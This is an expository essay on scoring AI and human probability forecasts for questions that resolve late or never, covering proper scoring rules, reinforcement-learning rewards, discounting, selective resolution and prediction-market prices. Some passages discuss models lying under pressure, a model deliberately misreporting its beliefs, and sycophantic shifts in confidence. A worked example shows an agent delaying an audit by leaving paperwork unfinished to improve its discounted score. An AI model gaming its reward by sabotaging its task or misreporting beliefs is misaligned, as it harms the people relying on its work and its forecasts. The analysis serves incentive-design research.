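# Eliciting AI beliefs about events that never resolve or resolve too late

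## Why does scoring a forecast require an outcome?

Belief elicitation is the practice of asking a person or a machine how likely something is, under rules that make an honest answer the best one to give. Weather services, economists and forecasting tournaments have done this for decades, mostly on questions that are answered soon afterwards, such as whether it rained or who won an election. Researchers now apply the same rules to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which will estimate the probability of a future event when asked. But many of the questions people most want to ask these models won't be answered for decades, if ever. We won't know the sea level in 2100 for another seventy-odd years, and we will never know how Britain would have fared if it had voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. The usual rules for rewarding honesty don't work on such questions because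 they need an outcome to compare the answer with.

### What a proper score rewards

A probability report is a number *p* between 0 and 1 that a forecaster gives for an event. Resolution is the moment when someone establishes whether the event happened, so that forecasts of it can be scored. The ground truth, *y*, is the actual outcome rather than anyone's estimate of it. It equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

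A scoring rule turns *p* and *y* into a number. The two best-known rules are old. Brier's quadratic score dates from 1950 and Good's logarithmic score from 1952. With the sign set so that higher is better, they are:

- Brier score: −(*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

Both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster's expected score is highest only when it reports the probability it actually holds. The first clear statement of that property came in 1956 from John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. (Statisticians often flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty, so a "low Brier score" in the literature is a good one.)

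Suppose a forecaster holds that an event has a 0.7 chance, and wonders whether to sound surer and report 0.9.

| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier | Expected logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.765 |

The bolder report scores better if the event happens, which the forecaster expects seven times in ten, but the loss in the other three cases outweighs the gain. More generally, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected Brier score of −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*, so reporting *q* gives the best expected score.

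Some scoring rules look sensible but reward exaggeration over honesty. One such rule gives a forecaster who reports probability *p* a score of *p* if the event happens and 1 − *p* if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects a score of 0.58 for reporting 0.7, 0.66 for reporting 0.9 and 0.70 for reporting 1.

The forecaster can calculate its expected score in advance from its own belief alone, but the scorer needs the outcome, *y*, to calculate the actual score. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question yields only one outcome, and that it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

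### How a score becomes a training signal

A human forecaster may respond to prize money, whereas a score affects a language model through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a program gives each one a number, called the reward, and an update changes the model's parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, for example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on some 7,000 questions drawn from the news. One asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model saw only articles published up to January 15, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It did this eight times per question. A separate resolver, which read later articles and never saw the forecasts, recorded the outcome.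 The training process then scored each attempt against that outcome, subtracted the average score of the eight attempts, and favoured those above average.

Training on any single question pushes the model toward the outcome rather than the probability the evidence supports. Suppose the event happens, and the model's four attempts gave 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their Brier rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.04 and −0.01, so the update favours 0.9 most, even if the evidence supported 0.7. Only questions that resolve the other way push the model's forecasts back down. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate.

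Training on a strictly proper scoring rule seems to work in aggregate. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score, and its Brier penalty on 965 held-out questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies roughly halved. Training with five different strictly proper rules produced five somewhat different forecasters, though mostly from a single run each. A strictly proper rule determines which probability the model should learn to report, but evidently not how close a finite training run will get to it.

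Other groups use much the same reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up Brier rewards over successive forecast dates, while *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions and gives −1, the worst possible Brier reward, to a response without a valid probability. All of these systems need the outcome *y* before they can update the model. Turtel and colleagues used questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days and excluded any they could not resolve unambiguously.

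### What "the model's belief" can mean

Strict propriety rewards a forecaster for reporting what it believes. It is fair to ask what that amounts to in a language model.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The researchers asked each question neutrally three times, added indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and recorded "no belief" where the answers conflicted. This separates honesty from accuracy. A model is lying if it contradicts its own neutral answer in order to mislead, whether or not its statement is true, so a model that states a falsehood it consistently holds is inaccurate but honest.

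A model's choices can provide a finer test of whether its stated probability captures everything it believes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and then, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability captured the model's whole belief, the diagnosis should add no information about the patient's true condition. It did add information in all sixteen pairings of model and medical dataset, though the amount was modest for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

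A workable definition of a model's belief is the probability that best accounts for its answers and choices on a question across different ways of asking. An honest report states that probability. The belief can be wrong, and it can differ from the number the model gives when asked.

Some researchers doubt that models have stable beliefs to report. Models change their answers when the framing changes, bet against their own stated odds, and give probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting social science experiments), with sixteen differently worded prompts per case. They checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest.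 It ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weak ones. In the best models, one plain request for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power.

That is decent evidence that strong models have something worth eliciting, at least on short, self-contained decisions. It is weaker evidence that a model has *one* belief. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the probabilities they stated came from which line of reasoning the model wrote before answering. A model may well have no single honest answer to a question about 2100, because its honest answer could change from run to run. Yamin and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting.

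### Four ways to lack an outcome

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that strict propriety survives when a forecast is unlikely to be scored. If a lottery picks one forecast in ten for scoring, every expected score shrinks to a tenth, and the honest report still has the highest expected score. Strict propriety is undermined when something removes or distorts the link between report and outcome.

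Scoring a forecast against its outcome assumes that the outcome arrives while a reward can still reach the forecaster. This assumption fails for a question like "Will the sea in 2100 be more than a metre above its level in 2000?" The outcome will be observable, but people discount a payment seventy years away so much that they care little about it, and no developer will delay a training update until 2100.

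Other questions depend on a condition. *If the United States adopts a national carbon tax by 2030, will its emissions fall by a fifth within five years?* If the tax isn't adopted, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. The British question above is the extreme case, a counterfactual. Everyone already knows that its condition failed, so a careful forecast of 0.3 and a careless one of 0.9 both earn nothing. Most policy advice is conditional in this way, and as Lehmann remarks, policy-makers rarely get evidence about the decision they did not take.

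Other questions have an answer that no one can check, such as whether Julius Caesar dreamed on the night before his murder. He either did or did not, so *y* exists, but proper scoring assumes that the person computing the score can see it. Lehmann's everyday example is a drug trial in which participants are asked whether they drank alcohol, which only they know.

Scoring a forecast assumes that the question has one definite answer *y*, and a loosely worded question doesn't. One judge of *Will AI have transformed the economy by 2035?* may take "transformed" to mean a doubling of growth, while another may take it to mean chatbots in every office. If every office has chatbots but growth hasn't doubled, a forecast of 0.8 gets −0.64 from the first judge and −0.04 from the second. A forecaster who knows this does best to report the probability that the judge will answer yes.

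Precise wording helps questions resolve, but requiring it can exclude many of them. Bosse and colleagues built an automated system that drafted 14,073 forecasting questions and kept 1,499 after filtering for quality, ambiguity, resolvability and duplicates. When an expert checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand, three had no valid resolution, two of them because the sources named in the question never published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions overall have no valid resolution, compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. That rate is good, but it covers only the questions kept, and the filter doesn't help anyone who wanted an answer to one that was discarded.

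A question can have several of these defects at once. Another problem, selective resolution, arises when the chance of scoring a forecast depends on the answer to the question. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an employee whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards.

### Why an unrewarded question is not neutral

One response is to ask without offering a reward. This is common with people, but working out what one really thinks takes effort, and in Lehmann's analysis, a respondent who gains nothing by it has no reason to bother.

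A language model poses a different problem because earlier training has already shaped its answers. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of a vast body of text, and a logarithmic score rewards it using the actual next word as the outcome. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that models fresh from this stage are well calibrated on factual questions when they answer briefly and confidence is measured by how often repeated samples agree. This is encouraging, but the score rewarded predicting what people write, and text about the sea level in 2100 contains writers' guesses rather than the outcome.

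Later training stages turn the raw model into an assistant, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning used for this systematically breaks the model's calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after such training on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers given a probability of 0.95 or more became 10 to 35 times as common, rising in one case from 50 to 1,768. The models were small, the study measured the probability of the generated words rather than a stated forecast, and the chat format accounted for part of the rise, but the direction matches other work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that asking an assistant model to state its confidence in words gives better calibration than using its word probabilities, but that the stated figures still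 tend to be too high.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists two likely causes of poor calibration. One is training on human approval, which can teach a model to shift its confidence towards the user's opinion. The other is benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 higher on average than admitting uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on right-or-wrong rewards worsened calibration and that adding a Brier term to the reward improved it, but a Brier term can only be computed when the correct answer is known.

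It is also unclear whether announcing a scoring rule in the prompt has much effect. When Yamin and colleagues told models that they would be scored by squared error, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed no more than they do when the same question is asked repeatedly, while Llama's changed considerably. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may already have been reporting their beliefs, or the announcement may not have given them any incentive. Outcomes would eventually show whether the probabilities were any good, but if a question never resolves, there is no way to tell a distorted answer from an honest one.

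The proposed remedies all replace the missing outcome with something else. Backtesting uses events that resolved after the model's training text ends, and proxy resolution uses an earlier or easier measurement. Conditional scoring scores only the forecasts whose condition came true. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum compare a report with the reports of others, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another panel's forecasts, and consistency checks compare a model's answers with each other. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting answers that no one can verify, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more honest. He advises scoring against the truth where it is available.

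## How do delay, discounting and selective resolution change the best report?

If a lottery picks one forecast in ten to score, honest reporting is still the best strategy because the chance of being scored is the same whichever answer is correct. Delay and missing outcomes often affect the two answers differently. A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve to yes next week, but it can't resolve to no until 2035. A firm that goes bankrupt can't pay the employee who predicted the bankruptcy. The outcome may be clear in such cases, but being right about one answer is worth more than being right about the other, so a forecaster that wants the best expected score should shift its report toward the answer that is worth more.

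### What unequal weights do to a proper score

Let *q* be the probability the forecaster holds and *p* the one it reports. Write *S*(*p*, 1) for the score that some strictly proper rule gives if the event happens, and *S*(*p*, 0) for the score if it doesn't. Now suppose the score carries an average weight *w*₁ when the answer is yes and *w*₀ when it is no. A weight can be a discount for delay, the chance that anyone ever computes the score, or the two combined. The forecaster's expected reward is

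*q* · *w*₁ · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *w*₀ · *S*(*p*, 0)

Dividing this by *q* · *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *w*₀ doesn't change which report is best, because *p* doesn't appear in the divisor. After the division, the numbers in front of the two scores add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. The expression is now the ordinary expected score of a forecaster who believes

*q*\* = *q* · *w*₁ / (*q* · *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *w*₀)

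Since the rule is strictly proper, the best report is *q*\*. Unless the forecaster is already certain, this equals *q* only when the two weights are equal. In terms of odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no), the best report is the forecaster's own odds multiplied by *w*₁/*w*₀.

The derivation holds for any strictly proper rule *S*, so switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score doesn't help. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits the general result to Gneiting and Ranjan, who showed in 2011 that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. A weight that the scorer fixes in advance, such as triple points for important questions, keeps the score proper because it is the same whichever answer turns out to be correct.

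Philosophers have met the same obstacle, because a person might reasonably care more about being wrong in some possible worlds than in others. Levinstein has claimed that no strictly proper score meeting a few standard conditions can reflect this. Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, argues that theories which ground rational belief in accuracy can accommodate it. Whoever is right, multiplying a strictly proper score by the importance of the outcome generally makes it no longer strictly proper.

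### Equal delay and the reward for effort

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each period of delay. At 0.95 a year, a reward thirty years away keeps 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of its value. If the question resolves in thirty years whatever the answer, the weights on yes and no are both 0.21, and the best report is still *q*.

The forecaster has less reason to work on *q*, though. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models this work with a biased coin. An expert must state the probability that tomorrow's flip will land heads, and can practise on the coin today at a fixed cost per flip. Suppose that every bias is initially equally likely, that each practice flip costs $1, and that the expert receives a fixed fee minus $1,000 times its Brier penalty. The *n*th flip then lowers the expected penalty by 1/(6(*n* + 1)(*n*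 + 2)). The eleventh flip is worth $1.07 and the twelfth 92 cents, so an expert that decides in advance how many to buy will buy eleven. If the payment comes thirty years later and the expert discounts it by a factor of 0.95 a year, the expert will buy four.

Both experts report honestly, but the one whose reward is delayed has less information to report. A language model's equivalent of flips might be longer reasoning or more searches, if its training also penalizes them. Developers usually set a model's discount factor. They also decide where an episode ends, which can cut off a late reward.

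### When yes can come early

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.30 chance that an event will happen within ten years. If it happens, it will happen at year 4, and the question resolves then. Otherwise the question resolves to no at year 10. At 0.95 a year, *w*₁ is 0.95⁴ = 0.815 and *w*₀ is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. The best report is

0.30 × 0.815 / (0.30 × 0.815 + 0.70 × 0.599) ≈ 0.37

A less patient forecaster, with a discount factor of 0.8, should report 0.62. If the event could happen on any of several dates, *w*₁ is the average discount over those dates.

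Human forecasters notice this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a user in the top 1% of the CSET-Foretell platform on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He said a yes would earn him a lot of points, but the question probably wouldn't resolve no for five years, and by then he wouldn't care about his points. His *w*₀ was therefore close to zero, which made his best report close to 1.

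A platform's scoring rule can weight forecasts unequally even if forecasters are patient. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, the public site from which "superforecasters" are recruited, averaged each forecaster's Brier penalty over the days a question stayed open. The first days' forecasts therefore made up the whole average if the question resolved early, but only a small part of it if the question ran to its deadline.

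Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and that otherwise the question will resolve to no after a year. For the forecast held during those two weeks, *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₀ is 2/52, so the best report is 74%. Sempere and Lawsen add a more extreme case, with a belief of 1% and a forecast held for one day out of two years. They give the best report as 99.86%, but the correct figure is about 88%. They seem to have entered the belief as 1 rather than 0.01.

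This may have affected real forecasts. The crowd's probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started out too high, roughly as the flawed rule would encourage. But a single question is weak evidence, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated it deliberately. The company behind the site told them that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during an earlier forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, where the other participants voted to keep the rule.

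### When one answer goes unscored

Delay only distorts the weights by degrees, but selective resolution can remove one of them. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.10 chance of a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, someone will certainly score the forecast. If it does happen, there is only a one in five chance that the scoring organisation survives and bothers. The best report is

0.10 × 0.2 / (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.02

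If nobody will score the forecast after a catastrophe, *w*₁ is zero, and the best report is also zero unless the forecaster is certain the catastrophe will happen. Even a forecaster who thinks it is 90% likely should report zero. The manager in Lehmann's bankruptcy example unwittingly creates this incentive.

The opposite mistake is more common in practice, because people review forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes how scoring forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards predicting disaster every time. Here *w*₀ is zero, so the best report is 1.

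The table applies the formula to a range of beliefs.

| Belief | Yes at year 4, no at year 10 | First two weeks on Good Judgment Open | Yes scored one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.64 |

In principle, a reader who knows the weights can undo the distortion by multiplying the reported odds by *w*₀/*w*₁. A report of 0.0217 in the last column then goes back to 0.10. This only works if the forecaster is maximising its expected score and assumes the same weights as the reader. It also can't recover anything from a report of exactly zero.

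A language model can acquire these distortions without being strategic. Suppose a developer writes a thousand questions in 2025 of the form "Will this happen by the end of 2034?" and trains a model in 2029 on those that have resolved. All of these will have resolved to yes, because none can resolve to no before the end of 2034. The reward will push the model towards 1 on all such questions, even if only a tenth of the events have happened so far. The developer has set *w*₀ to zero by leaving out the questions that are still open.

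### Repairs, and where they stop

If yes and no arrive at different times, the simplest repair is to give the reward for either outcome on the same date. In the ten-year example, the scorer would hold a reward earned at year 4 until year 10. Both weights become 0.599 and the best report returns to 0.30. This weakens the incentive, because the reward for a correct yes falls from 0.815 of its face value to 0.599. A developer could do the equivalent by holding back early answers until all the questions written at the same time have reached their deadline, but then none of those answers could be used for ten years.

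Sempere and Lawsen similarly propose that if a question on Good Judgment Open resolves a tenth of the way to its deadline, the platform should multiply the average penalty by a tenth. Each day's forecast then counts equally whenever the question resolves, which makes the scoring rule proper. But questions that resolve early are then worth few points, which annoys users. Metaculus already scored its questions this way and had to explain it in its FAQ.

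Another repair is to add interest to rewards until the forecaster receives them. If the forecaster discounts by 0.95 a year, a reward that grows by about 5.3% a year (a factor of 1/0.95) keeps its full value at any date, and both weights are 1. The interest rate has to match the forecaster's discount rate. At 4% interest, the same forecaster should report about 0.32 when its belief is 0.30, which is still slightly dishonest but much closer than the 0.37 it should report without interest. A scorer with many forecasters would need a different rate for each.

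Neither repair helps when some scores are never computed. The scorer can instead divide each computed score by the chance that it would have been computed given that answer. In the catastrophe example, the scorer multiplies scores in the surviving one-fifth of yes-worlds by five, so *w*₁ is 0.2 × 5 = 1. This weighting comes from medical statistics, where patients leave a study before anyone learns how long they lived. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) calls it the standard way of extending scores such as Brier's to patients who drop out.

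The scorer has to know the chance it is dividing by. Statisticians can estimate how often patients drop out, but nobody has observed how often a forecasting organisation survives a catastrophe, so that chance is a judgement. If the true chance is one in ten and the scorer assumes one in five, *w*₁ is 0.5 and the best report is about 0.05. Very small chances also require very large weights. At one in a hundred, each surviving score would count a hundred times, and the model would change abruptly in training whenever one appeared. If the chance is zero, weighting cannot correct the report because there are no surviving scores to weight.

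### Why negative scores reward delay

When the Brier and logarithmic scores are written so that higher is better, they are never above zero. A forecaster therefore loses points whenever a question resolves, unless its report was perfect, and loses none if the question never resolves.

Discounting makes a negative score less bad the later it arrives. This doesn't matter if the forecaster has no influence over when the question resolves, but an AI agent may well have some. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a project will pass an audit, believes the chance is 0.7, and also prepares the documents for the auditors. If the audit happens now, its honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.21. If the agent can delay the audit for ten years by leaving the paperwork unfinished, the same score is worth −0.13 today at a discount factor of 0.95 a year, so it does better to delay.

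Adding 1 to every score reverses the incentive. The agent now expects 0.79 if the question resolves immediately and 0.47 if it resolves in ten years, so it has a reason to rush the audit. The added 1 doesn't change the best report, even with unequal weights, because *p* doesn't appear in the extra terms. The designer can therefore choose the sign of the scores separately from the rule, but no single constant makes the agent indifferent to timing at every belief. The designer can achieve that by paying on a fixed date, provided the question resolves before then, or by adding interest at the agent's own discount rate.

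### Asking when instead of whether

A forecaster can also give the probability that the event will happen by each of many dates, so scoring can start before the final deadline. Statisticians call this a time-to-event forecast. If observation stops before the event happens, they call the outcome right-censored, meaning we know only that the event hadn't happened by then.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that scoring only the events that have already happened can favour a forecaster who predicts them too early. They simulated 10,000 products and five forecasters who predicted how many months each product would last. One forecaster had the most information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but systematically expected products to fail too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products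 had failed. On those products alone, the second forecaster had an average penalty of 0.237, which was better than the first forecaster's 0.315. A published method that tries to include the surviving products also ranked the second forecaster above the first when the cut-off was two months.

The correct method applies the cut-off to the forecast as well as to the outcome. One version treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, "Has it failed by this date?", and adds up the Brier penalties for every date before the cut-off. The scorer knows the answer to each of these questions, even for products that are still working. With a cut-off at six months, the better forecaster's penalty was 0.232 and the pessimist's was 0.275. A logarithmic version scores the probability the forecaster gave to the time the event happened, or, if it didn't happen before the cut-off, the total probability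 given to times after the cut-off.

Asking a separate question for each year also keeps an early yes from being discounted less than a later no. "Has it happened by the end of year 1?" is settled at the end of year 1 either way, so both answers carry the same discount. The scorer must still settle each year's question in its own year. If the event happens in year 4 and the scorer immediately settles the questions for years 5 to 10, a yes on those questions is again discounted less than a no.

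The method works even when most events haven't happened. Taggart and colleagues used it to compare two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would reach flood level. In more than 81% of cases, the river stayed below even the minor flood threshold throughout the seven-day forecast. One system still scored better at that threshold, with a penalty of 3.29 hours against 3.74, a statistically significant difference.

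Scoring forecasts at a cut-off date can't test what they say about later events. Two forecasters may agree that the sea has a 1% chance of rising a metre above its 2000 level by 2035, and disagree completely about 2100. In 2035 they will get identical scores. Taggart and colleagues prove that when observation stops at a fixed date, no scoring method can reward an honest forecast of the average time to an event, because the average depends on how long after that date the late events happen. A median can still be scored if it falls before the cut-off. If a forecaster says that an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2032, a scorer in 2035 can check whether it happened by then and score the forecast accordingly.

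*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to patients who leave a study at different times. It averages the score over the dates at which the researchers might have lost contact with each patient. The familiar weighting by the inverse probability of observation is a special case. Some existing methods calculate the weights from the forecast being evaluated, and in the paper's experiments this could rank a worse forecast above the true one.

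Their proof assumes that, given the known facts about a patient, leaving the study is unrelated to how long the patient would have lived. Selective resolution breaks this assumption. A bankrupt firm stops publishing accounts *because* it is bankrupt, so treating the missing accounts as ordinary missing data would make bankruptcy look rarer than it is. Even when the assumption holds, the score is strict only over the period in which observation has some chance of continuing.

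### Why long-dated market prices make poor labels

A developer who can't wait for the outcome might instead train a model on prices from a prediction market. Traders buy "yes" contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, or "no" contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't. People commonly read a price of 30 cents for the "yes" contract as a 30% probability. But traders could use their money for other things while they wait for the outcome.

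Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 2% chance of happening in ten years, and that money elsewhere earns 5% a year. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61 cents, today. A "yes" contract is therefore worth 0.02 × 61 = 1.2 cents, and a "no" contract is worth 0.98 × 61 = 60 cents. Since the two contracts together cost a dollar, "no" costs less than 60 cents only when "yes" costs more than 40. If "yes" costs between about 1 and 40 cents, no trader can expect to profit by correcting the price and holding the contract to the end.

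More generally, if *D* is today's value of a future dollar, a trader with belief *q* has no reason to trade at prices between *q* · *D* and 1 − (1 − *q*) · *D*. This band is 1 − *D* wide for any belief, which is about 5 percentage points for a one-year question and 39 for a ten-year one. A price of 50 cents on a ten-year question is therefore compatible with any shared belief from 19% to 81%. Using a Brier reward to train a model to match that price would teach it to predict the price, including any error the traders have no reason to correct.

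Traders can sell a long-term bet before it resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a bet on whether the world will warm by two degrees in a century. Someone who buys "yes" at 50 cents might sell at 80 cents after ten years of rapid warming. The chance to sell gives traders a reason to correct a price early, but only if relevant news arrives along the way. For a bet on who will win the 2100 presidential election, most of the relevant news won't arrive until 2099.

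The band only shows where a price could stay, but real long-dated prices do seem to sit too close to 50%. Page and Clemen's classic study examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a defunct exchange. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that the study found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents in markets with more than 100 days to run. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds the same bias towards 50% at long horizons on today's two largest exchanges, in every subject area it examined on Kalshi and in the comparable areas on Polymarket.

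Besides forgone interest, another possible cause is that traders misjudge distant events. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, tried to separate the two causes by studying Polymarket contracts whose outcomes traders regarded as nearly certain. One was a bet that Jesus Christ would not return in 2025, which cost around 96 cents for months. Few traders can have thought the chance of his return was as high as 4%. A buyer at that price would earn about 4.2%, roughly what a savings account pays, for locking the money up for most of the year.

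Gebele and Matthes used such contracts to estimate how much traders discount a delayed dollar at each horizon, and then adjusted other prices to remove that discount. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, underpricing grew with the time to settlement, and the adjustment removed between 48% and 88% of that trend. The 48% estimate is safer because it comes from the highest-priced contracts, where the least real doubt remains. The 88% estimate probably includes some doubt mistaken for discount. Beyond 180 days, the adjustment cut the mismatch between prices and actual frequencies by 20%, but it cut the Brier penalty, which measures error on individual questions, by only 0.6%.

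A developer can't simply apply one correction for interest. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that sports prices behave like probabilities in the middle of a contract's life but not in its final minutes, when there is little interest left to earn. It advises anyone using prices as probabilities to account for the time remaining and the type of contract.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket did the same for selected long-running markets in September 2025. Maresca noted in February 2026 that no market lasting much more than a year had yet run from start to finish under these policies, so he tested the effect of interest on simulated traders. In each of 400 sessions, ten copies of GPT-5.2 received private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%, and traded contracts that would pay out in either four days or two years.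 Theory predicted that, without interest, the longer wait would add about 6 percentage points of error, but it added only 0.72. Paying interest removed about 83% of that added error and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

So a price can stay close to the truth even when nobody gains much by correcting it. But I am wary of applying the 0.72 to real markets.

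Maresca had dropped the cautious traders after a pilot because they hardly took part, the remaining traders all received good evidence, and two years is much shorter than ten.

Evidence from the exchanges supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as interest should ensure, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. Polymarket's 4% programme may even increase the discount in markets that pay no interest, because traders can instead hold both "yes" and "no" in an eligible market and collect interest at little risk. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

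Interest also does nothing to solve the problem of effort. Astral Codex Ten considers a market that invests every stake in an index fund growing at 5% a year. After a century, the fund alone would multiply the money 131 times. A trader who also spotted and corrected a 5% mispricing would have 138 times the original stake, while one who put the same work into finding shares that grew at 6% a year would have 339 times.

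## How can a model be trained now on answers that come years later?

Market prices for distant events can differ greatly from what traders believe, so a developer would rather reward a model for matching what happened. To do that, the developer has to collect the model's forecast and wait for the event before scoring the forecast and updating the model. The wait is inconvenient for a question about next week, but it makes this kind of training impossible for a question about 2050.

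Most researchers avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model about events that happened after its training text ends but have already resolved. The answer isn't in the training text, but the developer knows it and can score the forecast immediately. This works for events a few weeks ahead, but backtesting a ten-year forecast requires a model trained on nothing from the past ten years, and such models are small and rather weak.

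### Two kinds of delay

Reinforcement learning algorithms often have a discount factor that applies to each step between an action and the reward, rather than to each year of waiting. If a model makes three searches before it forecasts, and the factor is 0.99 per action, the first search gets credit for 0.99³, or 97%, of the score. That credit is the same whether the event resolves next week or in 2050, because the model takes no further steps while the developer waits.

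Some developers don't discount within an attempt. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies the same score to every word of the model's reasoning. So this kind of training doesn't make a model impatient the way traders are, unless the developer deliberately counts days as steps.

The delay also leaves the developer short of data, because each question supplies its one answer only when it closes. A team that writes a thousand ten-year questions today will have little to train on until the mid-2030s, apart from the questions that resolve yes early, which are a misleading sample.

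The model will also have changed by then. An update raises or lowers the probability of the text the model wrote, so it works properly only if the model is still much the same. The algorithm can correct for changes by multiplying each update by the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But this ratio becomes extreme for long texts. *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model's forecasts were about 600 tokens (word pieces) long. At that length, the ratio is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390, if later training has made each token 1% more likely, and about 0.002 if it has made each token 1% less likely. A few old forecasts would then dominate the update.

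A developer can avoid this problem by storing the question and the evidence, then giving both to whichever model is current once the answer is known. However, that model's training data probably includes news from the intervening period, so it may recall the answer instead of working it out from the evidence.

The world will also have changed by the time the answers arrive. If a question written in 2026 asked about trade policy in 2036, training on its answer would reward ways of thinking that suited the decade from 2026 to 2036, but the developer would be using the model to forecast the decade after that.

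### Where the episode ends

An episode is the stretch of a model's behaviour whose total reward the developer uses for one update. Its boundary determines which consequences of that behaviour count toward the reward.

In the simplest design, which Turtel and colleagues use, the model's part ends when it states a probability. The score depends on a later event, but the training update credits it only to the reasoning that led to the forecast, so nothing the model does afterwards is rewarded or penalized.

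The episode can instead run until the question resolves. Suppose an agent forecasts in January that a product will ship by June and then spends five months writing code and emails for the project. The score in June would reward or punish all of that work.

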